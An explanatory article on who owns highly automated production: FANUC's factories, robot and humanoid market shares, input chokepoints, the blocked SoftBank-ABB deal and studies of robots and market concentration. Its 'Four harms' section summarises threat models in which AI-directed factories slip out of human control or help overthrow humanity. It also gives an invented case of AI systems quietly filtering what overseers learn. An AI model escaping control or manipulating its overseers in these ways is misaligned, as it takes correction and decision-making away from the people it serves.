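# Concentrated and Multipolar Ownership of Advanced Automated Production: Safety and Stability

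## What are concentrated and multipolar ownership of automated production?

Advanced automated production is manufacturing in which software-directed machines do nearly all of the physical work and planning. No industry works this way from end to end, but parts of some factories come close, and robot makers have begun to let AI models direct their machines. So it is now reasonable to ask who would own such production if it became common.

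Ownership of automated production is concentrated when one firm, or a few firms acting together, controls most of the capacity. It is multipolar when several independent firms each control enough capacity that none can dictate to the rest. Neither arrangement is obviously safer. A single owner has no rival to check it. Several owners may restrain one another, or may rush one another into taking risks, and one may grow until the others can no longer restrain it. Most owners are firms, but governments own some producers and protect or regulate many others.

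Writers on molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical way of building products atom by atom, first posed the question in the 1980s and 1990s. They expected such machines to build copies of themselves, so that whoever had them first might pull far ahead. AI-directed robots have revived the question. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note that the research group Forethought calls rough, describes a longer sequence in which AI first directs human workers, robots then replace them, and production moves to very small machines last.

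### A highly automated factory today

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and electronic controllers for machine tools, is the usual example of a highly automated manufacturer because its robots help to make its robots. In September 2018 it opened a plant near Mount Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, to machine robot parts. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes the process. A robot picks out jumbled raw workpieces with an electromagnet or a vacuum hand, and driverless carts link the stages. Thirteen robot cells do the cutting, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. In each cell, a robot finds the part with a vision sensor and loads and unloads the machine. A large robot then holds the part while a small one removes the rough edges. Machines also feed parts to a measuring station, and a conveyor runs to the building next door, where FANUC assembles robots.

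Small failures limit how long such a plant can run unattended. If a cell stops whenever a sensor misses a part, someone has to come, so FANUC's cells retry the failed step automatically. According to FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025), the first robot cells capable of 720 hours (thirty days) of continuous unmanned operation date from 2002, though that figure is a capability, not an average. Yaskawa, another Japanese robot maker, has used AI to work on the same problem. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that Yaskawa's AI-equipped robots now assemble other AI robots, and that letting them retry on their own raised the success rate in screw fastening from 99% to more than 99.9%, or from about ten failures per thousand screws to fewer than one.

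People still do a fair amount of work in FANUC's factories. The company's engineers have found visual inspection and the inspection of screws hard to automate. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* lists plants where workers assemble machine-tool spindles and the heavy parts of moulding machines alongside collaborative robots (robots designed to share a workspace with people). Shinichi Tanzawa, then the head of FANUC Europe, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that the company had more than 4,000 robots in its own factories and that some of the plants had only a handful of people. He said most of the factory staff do no manual labour and are engineers who get an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong.

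FANUC describes its factories as running unmanned for long stretches, mostly in machining, with engineers on call. Popular accounts go further. In IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), the computer scientist Toby Walsh describes a FANUC "dark factory" that has run since 2001 without lights, heat or human supervision. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the company's sheet-metal factory, which makes cabinets for robot controllers, opened in 2000 as its first attempt at full automation, but parts handling was inefficient and the line was prone to minor stoppages. FANUC changed the layout for a second building in 2011, added a third in 2016 and began to renew the first in 2022. Its goal for the renewed building is still to run long hours "with minimal staff".

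FANUC's employment figures support the same conclusion. The company had 6,327 employees in the year to March 2016 and 10,113 in the year to March 2025, a rise of about 60%, while sales rose by about 28%. Many of these employees work in service, sales and research around the world, so the figures don't measure factory staffing. Still, a company near the frontier of automation has not reduced its total workforce. Few assemblers of other products have automated even this much. An interviewee in the trade magazine Assembly attributed this to cost, saying that people improvise well and that a factory without them is uneconomical for goods such as cars, aircraft and appliances.

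### When robots build robots

Self-replicating production is a set of factories and robots that can together make more of the same factories and robots. Ordinary automation replaces people in some steps of making a product, but the plant's capacity stays at what its owner paid to install. A robot that helps to build robots is not enough on its own to make production self-replicating. Forethought thinks an individual robot probably won't be able to copy itself, and expects an array of machines across several factories, each making parts for other machines, so that the array as a whole can reproduce itself.

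FANUC covers much of that circle, though nobody has yet closed it. Besides robots, FANUC makes the motors, amplifiers and controllers that go into them, and it has its own die-casting, moulding, pressing, sheet-metal and painting plants. But it buys parts from multiple suppliers and does not make its own steel or power. People also have to plan, finance and build every new factory. FANUC America (2026), for example, announced a $90 million project to add 840,000 square feet in Michigan for the possible expansion of robot production, with completion due in late 2027 and 225 new jobs expected.

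The difference matters because of how capacity grows. An owner of ordinary automated plants adds capacity as fast as it can raise money and hire builders. Self-replicating capacity grows in proportion to itself, so the natural measure of its speed is the doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots, factories or other physical capital takes to double. With a doubling time of one year, 1,000 robots become 8,000 in three years if all of them work on making more. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for growth that then speeds up as automated factories build more and better automated factories. Whether an industrial explosion could carry one producer past all the others is the largest uncertainty about ownership.

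In practice, there is no sharp line between the two kinds of production. A firm might make 90% of what it needs to expand and get the rest from outsiders, so its growth rate would depend on them. Who owns the production of that remaining 10% can therefore matter as much as who owns the factories.

### Four layers, and who controls them

An automated production line has at least four layers that can belong to different owners: the AI that directs the work, the robots, the factory, and the key inputs, such as chips. FANUC's recent partnerships divide these layers among companies. FANUC America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI Through Collaboration with Google* (2026) announces a collaboration in which an AI agent powered by Google operates FANUC robots. *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (2026), which FANUC America published two months earlier,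 describes how the robots would use Nvidia's computing modules and simulation software. A carmaker that installed such a system in its own plant would own the factory and the robots, while Google would supply the AI and Nvidia the computing.

These systems are still a small part of the business. FANUC says it shipped just over 1,000 robots for AI-related uses between a trade fair in December 2025 and May 2026. Some years earlier, when the company built its 750,000th robot, it was making around 8,000 robots a month in total, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association.

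Each layer gives its owner a different kind of leverage. A robot maker usually gives up most of its control when it sells the machine. FANUC makes almost all its products in Japan, but 80% to 90% of the sites where they are installed are abroad, mostly in other companies' factories. A firm could therefore build half of the world's robots and control very little production, but it would control a great deal if it stopped selling them and used them itself. Owners of inputs get their leverage from scarcity. A chokepoint is an input that many producers need and very few suppliers can provide, so its owner can slow down other companies' factories. Walsh expects the existing technology giants to dominate the AI layer because newcomers cannot afford the infrastructure. He also sees a considerable but different advantage for industrial firms such as FANUC, Siemens and ABB, which have decades of process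 knowledge and equipment already at work in thousands of factories.

Different parties can also hold legal title to a factory and control of it. Title is ownership that a court would recognise, and control is the practical power to decide what the factory makes and for whom. Suppose a carmaker owns its plant and robots outright, but the AI that runs them is on a supplier's servers, and the supplier may alter or withdraw it. The carmaker can still sell the building, but it depends on the supplier to keep making vans. A government with no shares in the company may also have control if it can requisition the plant or forbid its exports.

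Control may shift without anyone noticing. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with an invented case. The US government places all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. A company named Apex AI gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The council keeps formal authority, while Apex's systems come to draft most of the proposals and filter what the other members learn. Events could go many other ways, but the example shows why a list of shareholders or council seats can be a poor guide to who decides.

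### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

A monopoly scores 1, and N equal firms score 1/N. Take a market in which one firm controls 80% of capacity and two others control 10% each. The HHI is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. With five equal firms it is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.5 in the first market and 5 in the second. (Competition authorities often work in percentages, so that the same two markets score 6,600 and 2,000.)

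The first market is a clear case of concentrated ownership and the second, if the five firms are independent, is a clear case of multipolar ownership. But the HHI can be misleading. Suppose one firm controls 45% of capacity and 55 tiny firms control 1% each. The HHI is 0.2025 + 0.0055, or about 0.21, almost the same as for five equal firms, although the large firm may well be able to dictate to each of the small ones. The HHI also understates concentration if it counts colluding firms separately. If three of the five equal firms act together, the market behaves like one with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, which has an HHI of 0.44 rather than 0.20. Two equal firms, with an HHI of 0.50, barely count as multipolar, since a single agreement between them would concentrate control.

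The HHI also depends on which layer the shares describe. If five carmakers with equal market shares all run their plants on one company's AI, the HHI is 0.20 for factories and 1 for the AI layer. Assessing whether ownership is concentrated therefore requires computing the index for each layer and determining which layer gives its owners control. Current market shares, covered in the next section, look quite different from one layer to another.

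### Four harms

The safety question is about four possible harms: an owner uses automated production to seize power; people lose control of the production system; haste causes accidents or misuse; and people lose bargaining power because nobody needs their work. All four are forecast for production far more automated than FANUC's.

Concentrated ownership could make it easier for a small group to seize power, because large undertakings have so far needed many people, who can refuse, leak or strike. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. A small group with an AI workforce would not have to win over so many people, and if it also had factories that could make weapons, it might not have to win over soldiers either. Forethought argues that if physical production speeds up quickly, a country that leads in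 AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. Economic power is much less concentrated today. By 80,000 Hours' figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that a group that took over one government would still be far from deciding everything, because no single institution does that now.

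Even without an ambitious owner, people could lose control of automated production if the AI systems directing it pursued goals that nobody chose and people couldn't stop them. Forethought notes that many of the routes by which AI could overthrow humanity involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster automated building would bring the danger sooner. At FANUC, an engineer answers the alarm and can halt the machine. The concern is about factories where no one understands the system well enough to do that, or where so much depends on the output that no one dares to.

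Haste is the harm most closely tied to rivalry. A firm that fears being overtaken may skip tests or sell a dangerous capability to a customer it would otherwise turn away. 80,000 Hours makes this point about armies, which it expects to be cautious with autonomous systems unless competition or conflict between great powers rushes them. The same reasoning plausibly applies to factories, but that claim needs its own evidence.

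Workers and citizens could lose bargaining power without an accident or a plot. Workers now have some power over employers because production stops without them. Governments, besides any duty they feel, have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that this selfish reason would disappear, even in countries that still held elections, if automation ended the state's dependence on its citizens' work and AI companies supplied most of its revenue. Adding more owners would not by itself restore bargaining power, because fifty competing firms that can produce without workers need them no more than a single firm does.

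## Who owns automated production today?

No public register lists the owners of the world's automated factories. The nearest substitute is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) annual robot count, which is broken down by the country where robots are installed, not by owner. Analysts count humanoid robots by maker, but their totals differ by thousands of units. The available supply shares for most of the inputs that robot makers depend on are round estimates.

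### Industrial robots

The industrial robots in IFR's statistics are mostly programmable arms that weld, lift, paint or assemble. Factories installed 603,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026). China installed 354,000, or 59%, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). The United States installed almost 38,500, Japan 36,219, South Korea 30,000 and Germany just under 25,000. If each country were a firm, the HHI would be about 0.36, with China contributing 0.34.

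China's share of the robots already at work is smaller, at roughly 43% at the end of 2024. It had 2,027,000 robots then, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025), while Japan had 450,500, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). The world total grew 9% in 2025 to about 5 million, so it must have been about 4.7 million a year earlier. China's share will keep rising as long as it installs more than half of all new robots.

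These shares show where robots are, not who owns them. A robot in Shanghai may belong to a German or American carmaker, and ownership of the machines is probably very scattered. Even FANUC had only about 4,000 robots in its own factories in 2021, less than 0.1% of today's stock. Location still matters, though, because a government may be able to control the robots on its territory, and China's 43% is a rough measure of how much of the world's robot stock Beijing could control.

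Four companies have long led industrial robot manufacturing: FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, ABB of Switzerland and KUKA of Germany. The Chinese appliance maker Midea bought about 95% of KUKA's shares in a deal that closed in January 2017, and it forced out the remaining small shareholders in 2022. ABB agreed in 2025 to sell its robotics division to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, but China has prohibited the sale, and ABB still owned the division in early December 2026.

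Chinese robot makers have taken over more than half of their home market. They sold 195,000 robots there in 2025, by the IFR's count, or about 32% of all robots installed worldwide. Their sales rose 15% from the year before, but the Chinese market grew 20%, so their share fell from 57% to 55%. Foreign makers sold the other 159,000 or so, about four times as many robots as all American factories installed that year, so they would lose a lot of sales if China shut them out.

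There is no reliable public breakdown of the world market by maker. IFR collects data from nearly all suppliers but describes its tables as broken down by country, application and industry. The shares of FANUC and ABB can be roughly estimated. If FANUC still makes about 8,000 robots a month, as it did some years ago, its 96,000 a year would be about 16% of the robots installed in 2025. ABB's robotics division had revenue of $2.28 billion in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *SoftBank Acquires ABB's Robotics Business for $5.4B*. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of a year's installations at $16.7 billion, which would give ABB about 14%. That is probably too high, since the division's revenue likely includes service and spare parts as well as new robots. Even if both estimates were off by half, neither company would be close to a majority.

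### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots usually have a head, a torso and two arms, and their makers hope to use them in workplaces designed for people. The market is so new that analysts disagree on its size. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments in 2025. The leaders in its count were all Chinese: AgiBot with 5,168 units (39%), Unitree with 4,200 and UBTech with 1,000 (TechNode, 2026). A rival firm, IDC, counted nearly 18,000, according to *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026). On IDC's total, AgiBot's 5,168 units would be 29% of the market.

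Part of the gap may come from definitions, because IDC also includes machines of "semi-human form". But estimates from a single analyst have also changed. In June 2026 Fortune (2026), also citing Omdia, put Unitree's 2025 total at more than 5,000 units, at least 800 above the January figure. The ranking of countries is more certain than the ranking of firms. Fortune gives the American companies Figure AI and Tesla a few hundred units each or fewer, and cites a Barclays estimate that Chinese robots were around 85% of the world's humanoids that year.

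The 2026 totals are closer together. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year and cites Counterpoint Research, another market analyst, for a 43.1% share, which implies a world total of about 22,500. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives IDC's figure of more than 19,000 units for China in the same six months, or 77.9%, which implies a total of about 24,400. The estimates now differ on China's share. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) puts it at 97% for the first three quarters. IDC may be counting robots received by customers in China, while Bloomberg's figure covers robots made by China's industry, but the published summaries are too brief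 to confirm this.

Counterpoint's figures for humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 are detailed enough to compute an HHI. *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the five largest makers' shares of the just over 16,000 units shipped worldwide.

| Maker | Share of units shipped | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 28.8% | 0.0829 |
| Unitree | 26.1% | 0.0681 |
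| UBTech | 19.8% | 0.0392 |
| Booster Robotics | 5.3% | 0.0028 |
| Galbot | 5.0% | 0.0025 |
| All others together | 15.0% | 0 to 0.0075 |
| Total | 100% | 0.196 to 0.203 |

The last 15% adds almost nothing to the HHI if dozens of tiny firms share it. No firm outside the top five can have more than 5.0%, so the last 15% adds at most 0.0075, which is the case when three firms have 5% each. Either way the HHI is about 0.20, the same as for five equal firms.

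A quarter earlier the market was more concentrated, with an HHI of at least 0.23 for the first half. AgiBot's 43.1% share alone contributes 0.186. The top five together held 86%, so the other four shared about 43%, which adds at least 0.046 even if they split it equally. The combined share of the top five hardly changed between the two periods, but the leader lost about fourteen percentage points to the firms behind it. Rankings in a market like this do not last long. China's economic planners have warned of a bubble in the sector, according to The Straits Times, so some of these makers may not survive.

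All five of the largest makers are Chinese. If the Chinese government could direct them as one firm, a 97% share would put the HHI at 0.94 or more. There is no sign that it does so, and the five compete hard for the same customers. But Fortune describes massive state support for the industry, and a common sponsor makes them less independent than the table suggests.

Shipments of humanoid robots are a poor measure of productive capacity because most of the robots do not make anything. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and recording data to train robots. About 19% went to service and guidance work, such as receiving visitors. That leaves at most about a fifth for factories, warehouses and everything else.

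According to Counterpoint's third-quarter analysis, as reported by IT之家, parks, shops and other public places account for most of the growth, while uses in manufacturing and logistics are still in trials. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. AgiBot's factory models load machines and assemble parts at a few partner companies. UBTech has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its factory humanoid, to 5,000 units. Even if UBTech meets that target and every one of those robots goes to work, they will equal less than 1% of the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

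### Chokepoints

Ownership of the key inputs is much more concentrated than ownership of robots. Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that control of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing gives a few companies and countries power over everyone who depends on them.

Supply is most concentrated in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines, so the HHI of that layer is 1. The usual figures for other inputs are round industry estimates from 2025 or earlier, and are reliable only as orders of magnitude. By these estimates, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates about 90% of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia accounts for 80% to 90% of AI chip sales. Nvidia's share is uncertain because Google and Amazon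 design AI chips largely for their own data centres, and sales figures may not include those chips.

Two of the chokepoints are mechanical. The motors in a robot's joints need strong permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China produces about 90% of them. Many firms share that production, so no single company controls magnets the way ASML controls lithography. A joint also needs a precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong and exact movement. Nabtesco of Japan says it has about 60% of the world market for the reducers in medium and large industrial robots.

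For humanoids, the reducer, the motor and their controls usually come as a single unit, the actuator. There is no reliable figure for any one maker's share of actuators, but prices give an idea of how far buyers depend on China. In 2025 a set for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers and $58,000 on average from elsewhere, by an estimate from the bank Morgan Stanley that appears in UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). A company that wanted to build 100,000 humanoids without Chinese actuators would pay about $3.6 billion more for them. (Most humanoids sold so far must use cheaper parts than these. IDC's figures for 2025, $440 million of revenue on nearly 18,000 units, work out at less than $25,000 for a whole robot.)

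China will require licences for some of these exports from 29 December 2026. The rules cover legged robots that exceed any one of several limits, such as a weight of 80 kg with batteries or a speed of 20 km/h, according to HeadTopics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs*. Finished two-legged humanoids appear to be largely exempt, although early headlines described the rules as curbs on humanoids. The rules on components probably matter more to foreign producers. They cover certain integrated joints and the software for controlling and training legged robots, which foreign firms would need to build their own machines. A licence requirement is weaker than a ban, but it gives Beijing a say in who can buy.

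On the US side, the communications regulator in July 2026 banned foreign models of humanoid and four-legged robots, and in October President Trump called imports of industrial robots a threat to national security, UA.News reports. If both governments continue this way, shares within each bloc will be more useful to track than world shares.

Nobody publishes how many robots each AI model controls, so there are no reliable market shares for these models. A count would also go out of date quickly, because a factory can change its software far more easily than its robots. The market is small so far, since most of the five million industrial robots still run fixed programs. FANUC is working with Google and Nvidia, while AgiBot and Galbot build models for their own machines.

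The wider AI industry gives some idea of how this layer could develop. Marciniak argues that a company that already owns cloud data centres can reserve scarce chips for itself, spread its costs over many services and build its own model into software that customers already use. He also acknowledges that running models is getting cheaper and that some developers release models anyone can download and adapt. Both make it easier to enter the market, but newcomers still depend on the owners of chips and cloud data centres.

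### Firms that own several layers

A firm that owned the AI, the robots and the factories would depend on fewer outsiders. Several firms are trying to own all three, and some are much further along than others.

Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker, already owns factories and a robot maker. It bought control of Boston Dynamics, the American company behind the Atlas humanoid, from SoftBank in 2021. Hyundai does not yet use the robots at scale, but it announced in January 2026 that Atlas would start work at its car plant in Georgia in 2028.

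Tesla has its own car and battery plants, designs its own AI chips and develops the Optimus humanoid, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, also controls the AI developer xAI. On paper these cover nearly all the layers, but Tesla shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025 and has relied on outside foundries to make its chips. Optimus also uses many Chinese components, according to UA.News, so the new Chinese licences could delay Tesla's production.

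AgiBot has gone furthest among the humanoid makers. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that it has launched its own joint system and its own AI model for robots, and that a spin-off, AgiLink, has made more than 15,000 robot hands. AgiBot has no factories that make anything other than robots, since it sells its machines to other companies.

Some AI investors would start by buying manufacturers. Project Prometheus, an AI company that Jeff Bezos helps to run, works on models for engineering and manufacturing, and the press has reported plans to buy industrial companies and automate them. Buying a manufacturer gives more direct control than selling it software, because the owner decides what it makes. But reported plans are weaker evidence than an announced deal, and much weaker than a completed one.

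In October 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy all of ABB's robotics division, which has about 7,000 employees, for $5.375 billion, but the deal failed. The purchase would have given it full ownership of one of the four established robot makers. Most of its other holdings are stakes that give it influence at best. According to TechRepublic, it already had stakes in Skild AI, which develops AI for robots, the robot maker Agile Robots and the warehouse automation firm AutoStore, and it had agreed to invest $2 billion in the chipmaker Intel. It is also one of the main shareholders of OpenAI.

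The European Commission approved ABB's sale of its robotics business to SoftBank in March 2026, as cash.ch's *ABB erhält von EU-Kommission grünes Licht für Verkauf von Roboter-Sparte* reported. On 5 November ABB confirmed that China's office for the security review of foreign investment had prohibited the sale. dpa-AFX's *China Blocks SoftBank's Acquisition Of ABB Robotics Business* (2026) describes a ban on the whole acquisition, while the investor page *SoftBank Aktie* (2026) describes a ban on the purchase of the Chinese business only. China could intervene in a sale between a Swiss and a Japanese company because ABB has a robot factory in Shanghai that opened in 2022, and reportedly makes 90% of its robots for the Chinese market in China.

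*ABB und Softbank erwägen für Robotik offenbar Abspaltung des China-Geschäfts* (cash.ch), summarising a Financial Times account, reports that Chinese officials imposed the ban because they feared that data from robot operations would go abroad and train AI models there, possibly including OpenAI's. If robots send data back to their maker after they are sold, the maker gets something valuable from every customer's factory, and whoever buys the maker gets that too. Beijing seems to have treated the data as part of what SoftBank was buying.

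SoftBank and ABB are now looking for a way around the ban. The Standard's *SoftBank, ABB consider China carve-out to salvage robotics deal* reports that one option is to separate the Chinese business and give it different owners, although people close to the talks told Bloomberg that this might fail. ABB could also find another buyer or list the division on the stock exchange, which was its original plan. Citing Reuters, the Russian technology site iXBT adds in *Китай заблокировал продажу робототехнического бизнеса ABB за $5,4 млрд японской SoftBank* (2026) that the talks could run into early 2027 and that China accounts for about 30% of the division's business. Buying the division without its Chinese business would leave SoftBank with a robot maker cut off from the country that installs 59% of the world's new industrial robots.

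## Does automation push production into fewer hands?

No single firm owns a large share of the world's robots today, although a few suppliers dominate some of the inputs. Whether ownership stays dispersed depends largely on whether automation gives big producers an advantage over small ones. There are good theoretical reasons to think it does. Studies of robots that factories bought through about 2018 mostly find such an advantage, though a modest one. The advantage may also shrink as automation gets easier to adopt.

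### Why size helps

Designing an automated line, writing its software and training the people who look after it are mostly fixed costs, which do not rise with output. Suppose they come to $10 million a year, and automation cuts the other costs of a product from $20 a unit to $16. A firm that makes 5 million units a year saves $20 million and comes out $10 million ahead. A firm that makes 1 million units would save only $4 million, so it does not automate. The large firm's cost is now $18 a unit against $20 for the small one, and it can use the difference to win customers and grow.

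The effect on the gap between the firms depends on which cost falls. If cheaper robots cut the automated cost from $16 to $12 a unit, the large firm's total cost falls to $14 a unit. The small firm would save $8 million by automating, less than the $10 million fixed cost, so it stays at $20 and the gap triples to $6. If instead the fixed cost falls from $10 million to $2 million, both firms automate and the gap shrinks to $1.60. Much of the disagreement about automation and concentration is about which of these costs will fall faster.

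Economies of scale more broadly include any fall in unit cost as output rises. A large producer can buy parts in bulk, or keep one team of engineers on call for fifty robot cells instead of five. Most such savings eventually run out. Once a plant is as big as its machines and delivery distances allow, a firm that wants more output has to build a second plant, and a rival may be able to build that plant just as cheaply. If an efficient plant made 250,000 cars a year and the world bought 80 million, there would be room for 320 plants. Savings on software can continue beyond a single plant, because a firm can spread the cost of software over every plant it owns.

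Large firms can usually borrow more cheaply too. Suppose an automated line costs $100 million and lasts ten years. A firm that borrows at 6% pays about $13.6 million a year, and a firm that borrows at 10% pays about $16.3 million, which is 20% more. The higher rate raises a plant's total costs by 4% if machinery makes up a fifth of them, and by 16% if it makes up four-fifths. The same difference in interest rates therefore matters more as machines replace workers. These rates are illustrative, and the robot studies described below do not separate the effect of cheaper borrowing from the other benefits of size.

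The last advantage is data. The firm with the most machines at work can collect the most data from them, use it to improve its robots, and then sell more robots. The extra data probably matters most for rare failures. Observing a hundred failures takes about 100,000 attempts if a robot fails once in a thousand, but 10 million if it fails once in 100,000, and a large fleet makes 10 million attempts far sooner than a small one. A small maker can also simulate failures or provoke them in a laboratory, so it is hard to say how much a large fleet helps.

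### The learning curve

A learning curve is the regular fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output is everything a firm has made so far, not what it makes in a year. The usual formula is

c(Q) = c₁ × Q^(−b)

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is cumulative output and b sets the speed of learning. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls 20% with each doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, which makes b about 0.322.

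Now take two firms with the same first-unit cost. Firm A has made 60% of all the units so far and firm B has made 40%. Dividing A's cost by B's removes c₁ and the total number of units:

c_A / c_B = (60/40)^(−0.322) ≈ 0.88

A's unit costs are about 12% below B's.

This assumes that each firm learns only from its own production. In practice, firms hire one another's engineers, buy the same machines and take apart one another's products. This spread of a leader's methods to others is technological diffusion. Suppose each firm learns from half of the other's output. A's experience is then 60 + 20 = 80, B's is 40 + 30 = 70, and the ratio becomes

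c_A / c_B = (80/70)^(−0.322) ≈ 0.96

The gap falls to about 4%. Diffusion reduces larger leads by a similar proportion.

| Shares of all output so far | Leader's cost advantage if firms learn only from themselves | Leader's cost advantage if each learns from half of the other's output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 12% | 4% |
| 75% and 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 90% and 10% | 51% | 16% |

The advantage also shrinks if the rival matches the leader's new output. Suppose A has made 60 units and B 40, and each then makes another 100. Their totals are now 160 and 140, and the gap has fallen from 12% to 4%, even without diffusion. If A instead keeps making 60% of all new units, the gap stays at 12% however much the two produce. A therefore has to go on outselling B to keep its lead from shrinking, though lower costs make that easier.

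The 20% rate is an assumption. Solar panels have followed roughly that rate for decades, but rates vary considerably between products. It is also unclear how well rates from ordinary factories apply to machines run by software. A firm can copy a software improvement to all its machines overnight, which should speed up its learning, but a departing employee or a thief can copy the same file. If A and B both run their plants on one supplier's AI, and the supplier learns from all the output, the gap between A and B could close completely.

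### What earlier robots did

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used US census data going back to 1982 to argue that if technology or globalisation pushes sales towards the most productive firms in an industry, a few "superstar firms" will come to dominate it. Economists later studied whether robots shift sales in this way.

The French evidence is the most direct, because it identifies which firms bought robots. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed 55,390 manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. Using a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files, they found that 598 had bought industrial robots. These firms were about 1% of the total but had 20% of the employment. The *Online Appendix for “Competing with Robots”* reports that 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, as did 15% of those with 250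 to 5,000, but only 2% of those with 10 to 250 and 0.1% of the smallest.

The authors then compared robot buyers with other firms, adjusting for firms' initial size, productivity, industry and local area. Over the five years, value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew about 20% more at the buyers, and hours worked grew about 11% more. These figures fell to about 9% and 5% when larger firms were given more weight.

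Part of this growth came at rivals' expense. A rise of 10 percentage points in robot adoption by a firm's competitors, measured by their share of sales, was associated with a 2.5% fall in the firm's employment and a 2.1% fall in its value added, though only the employment result is statistically significant. Since the buyers tended to be large already, sales probably became more concentrated. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that firms with better prospects may be more likely to buy robots, so some buyers might have grown anyway.

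Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, found a similar pattern in survey data on Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that were already doing well were more likely to adopt robots. Adopters then raised output by 20% to 25% within four years and employment by about 10%, while firms without robots lost jobs.

*Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner, 2020) covered France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden between 2004 and 2013. The study had no data on which firms had robots, so it measured how firms changed when their industry installed more of them. When an industry doubled its robots, productivity rose by about 1.3% over five years in the fifth of firms that were already the most productive, with no clear change in the others. Markups, which measure how far prices exceed costs, rose by about 3% in the tenth of firms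 where they were already highest and fell by about 2% in most others.

These European results are less solid than the French ones. The gains of the top fifth were no longer statistically significant when robot installations in other countries were used to separate the effect of robots from other changes in the industry. The sample also leaves out firms that entered or left the market, so it cannot show whether robots kept newcomers out.

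*Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Firooz, Liu and Wang, 2025) studied sales concentration in 12 US industry groups from 2007 to 2018. The top 1% of listed firms had about 31% of sales on average. A tenfold rise in robots per worker was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in that share. The estimate was about 9 points when the study used earlier robot adoption in five European countries to filter out causes specific to American industries. The top firms' share of employment did not change detectably, so measuring concentration by employment would miss this effect.

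The sample has only 117 observations and leaves out carmaking, one of the heaviest users of robots, because the data included too few listed carmakers. The paper also warns against treating the results as proof that robots cause concentration. Even taken at face value, the estimates are far from showing a drift to monopoly. Robots per worker in US manufacturing quadrupled after the early 2000s, but the average share of sales held by an industry's four largest firms rose only from about 40.5% in the late 1990s to 43.5% in 2012.

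Firooz and colleagues also built a model in which a firm must pay a fixed cost to use robots. With its parameters set to match US data, a 40% fall in the relative price of robots, about what happened over two decades, accounts for roughly half of the rise in sales concentration. Cheaper robots first help the large firms that already have them. Once robots are cheap enough, medium-sized firms adopt them too and take sales back from the top 1%, so concentration falls. The fixed cost is an assumption of the model, so the results show that it could have had this large an effect but don't prove that it did.

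All of these studies cover earlier machines. Most of the robots ran fixed programs, and people still did much of the work around them. AI-directed robots could raise or lower the fixed cost. They may need less programming for each new task, which would help small firms, but they may also depend on large models and fleets that few firms can afford.

### AI and concentration since 2010

Some newer evidence covers AI, although it is not specific to factories. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) used firms' job advertisements for workers with AI skills as a sign of AI adoption. They compared changes in AI hiring with changes in concentration across almost 90 US industries. They describe the paper as an incomplete draft.

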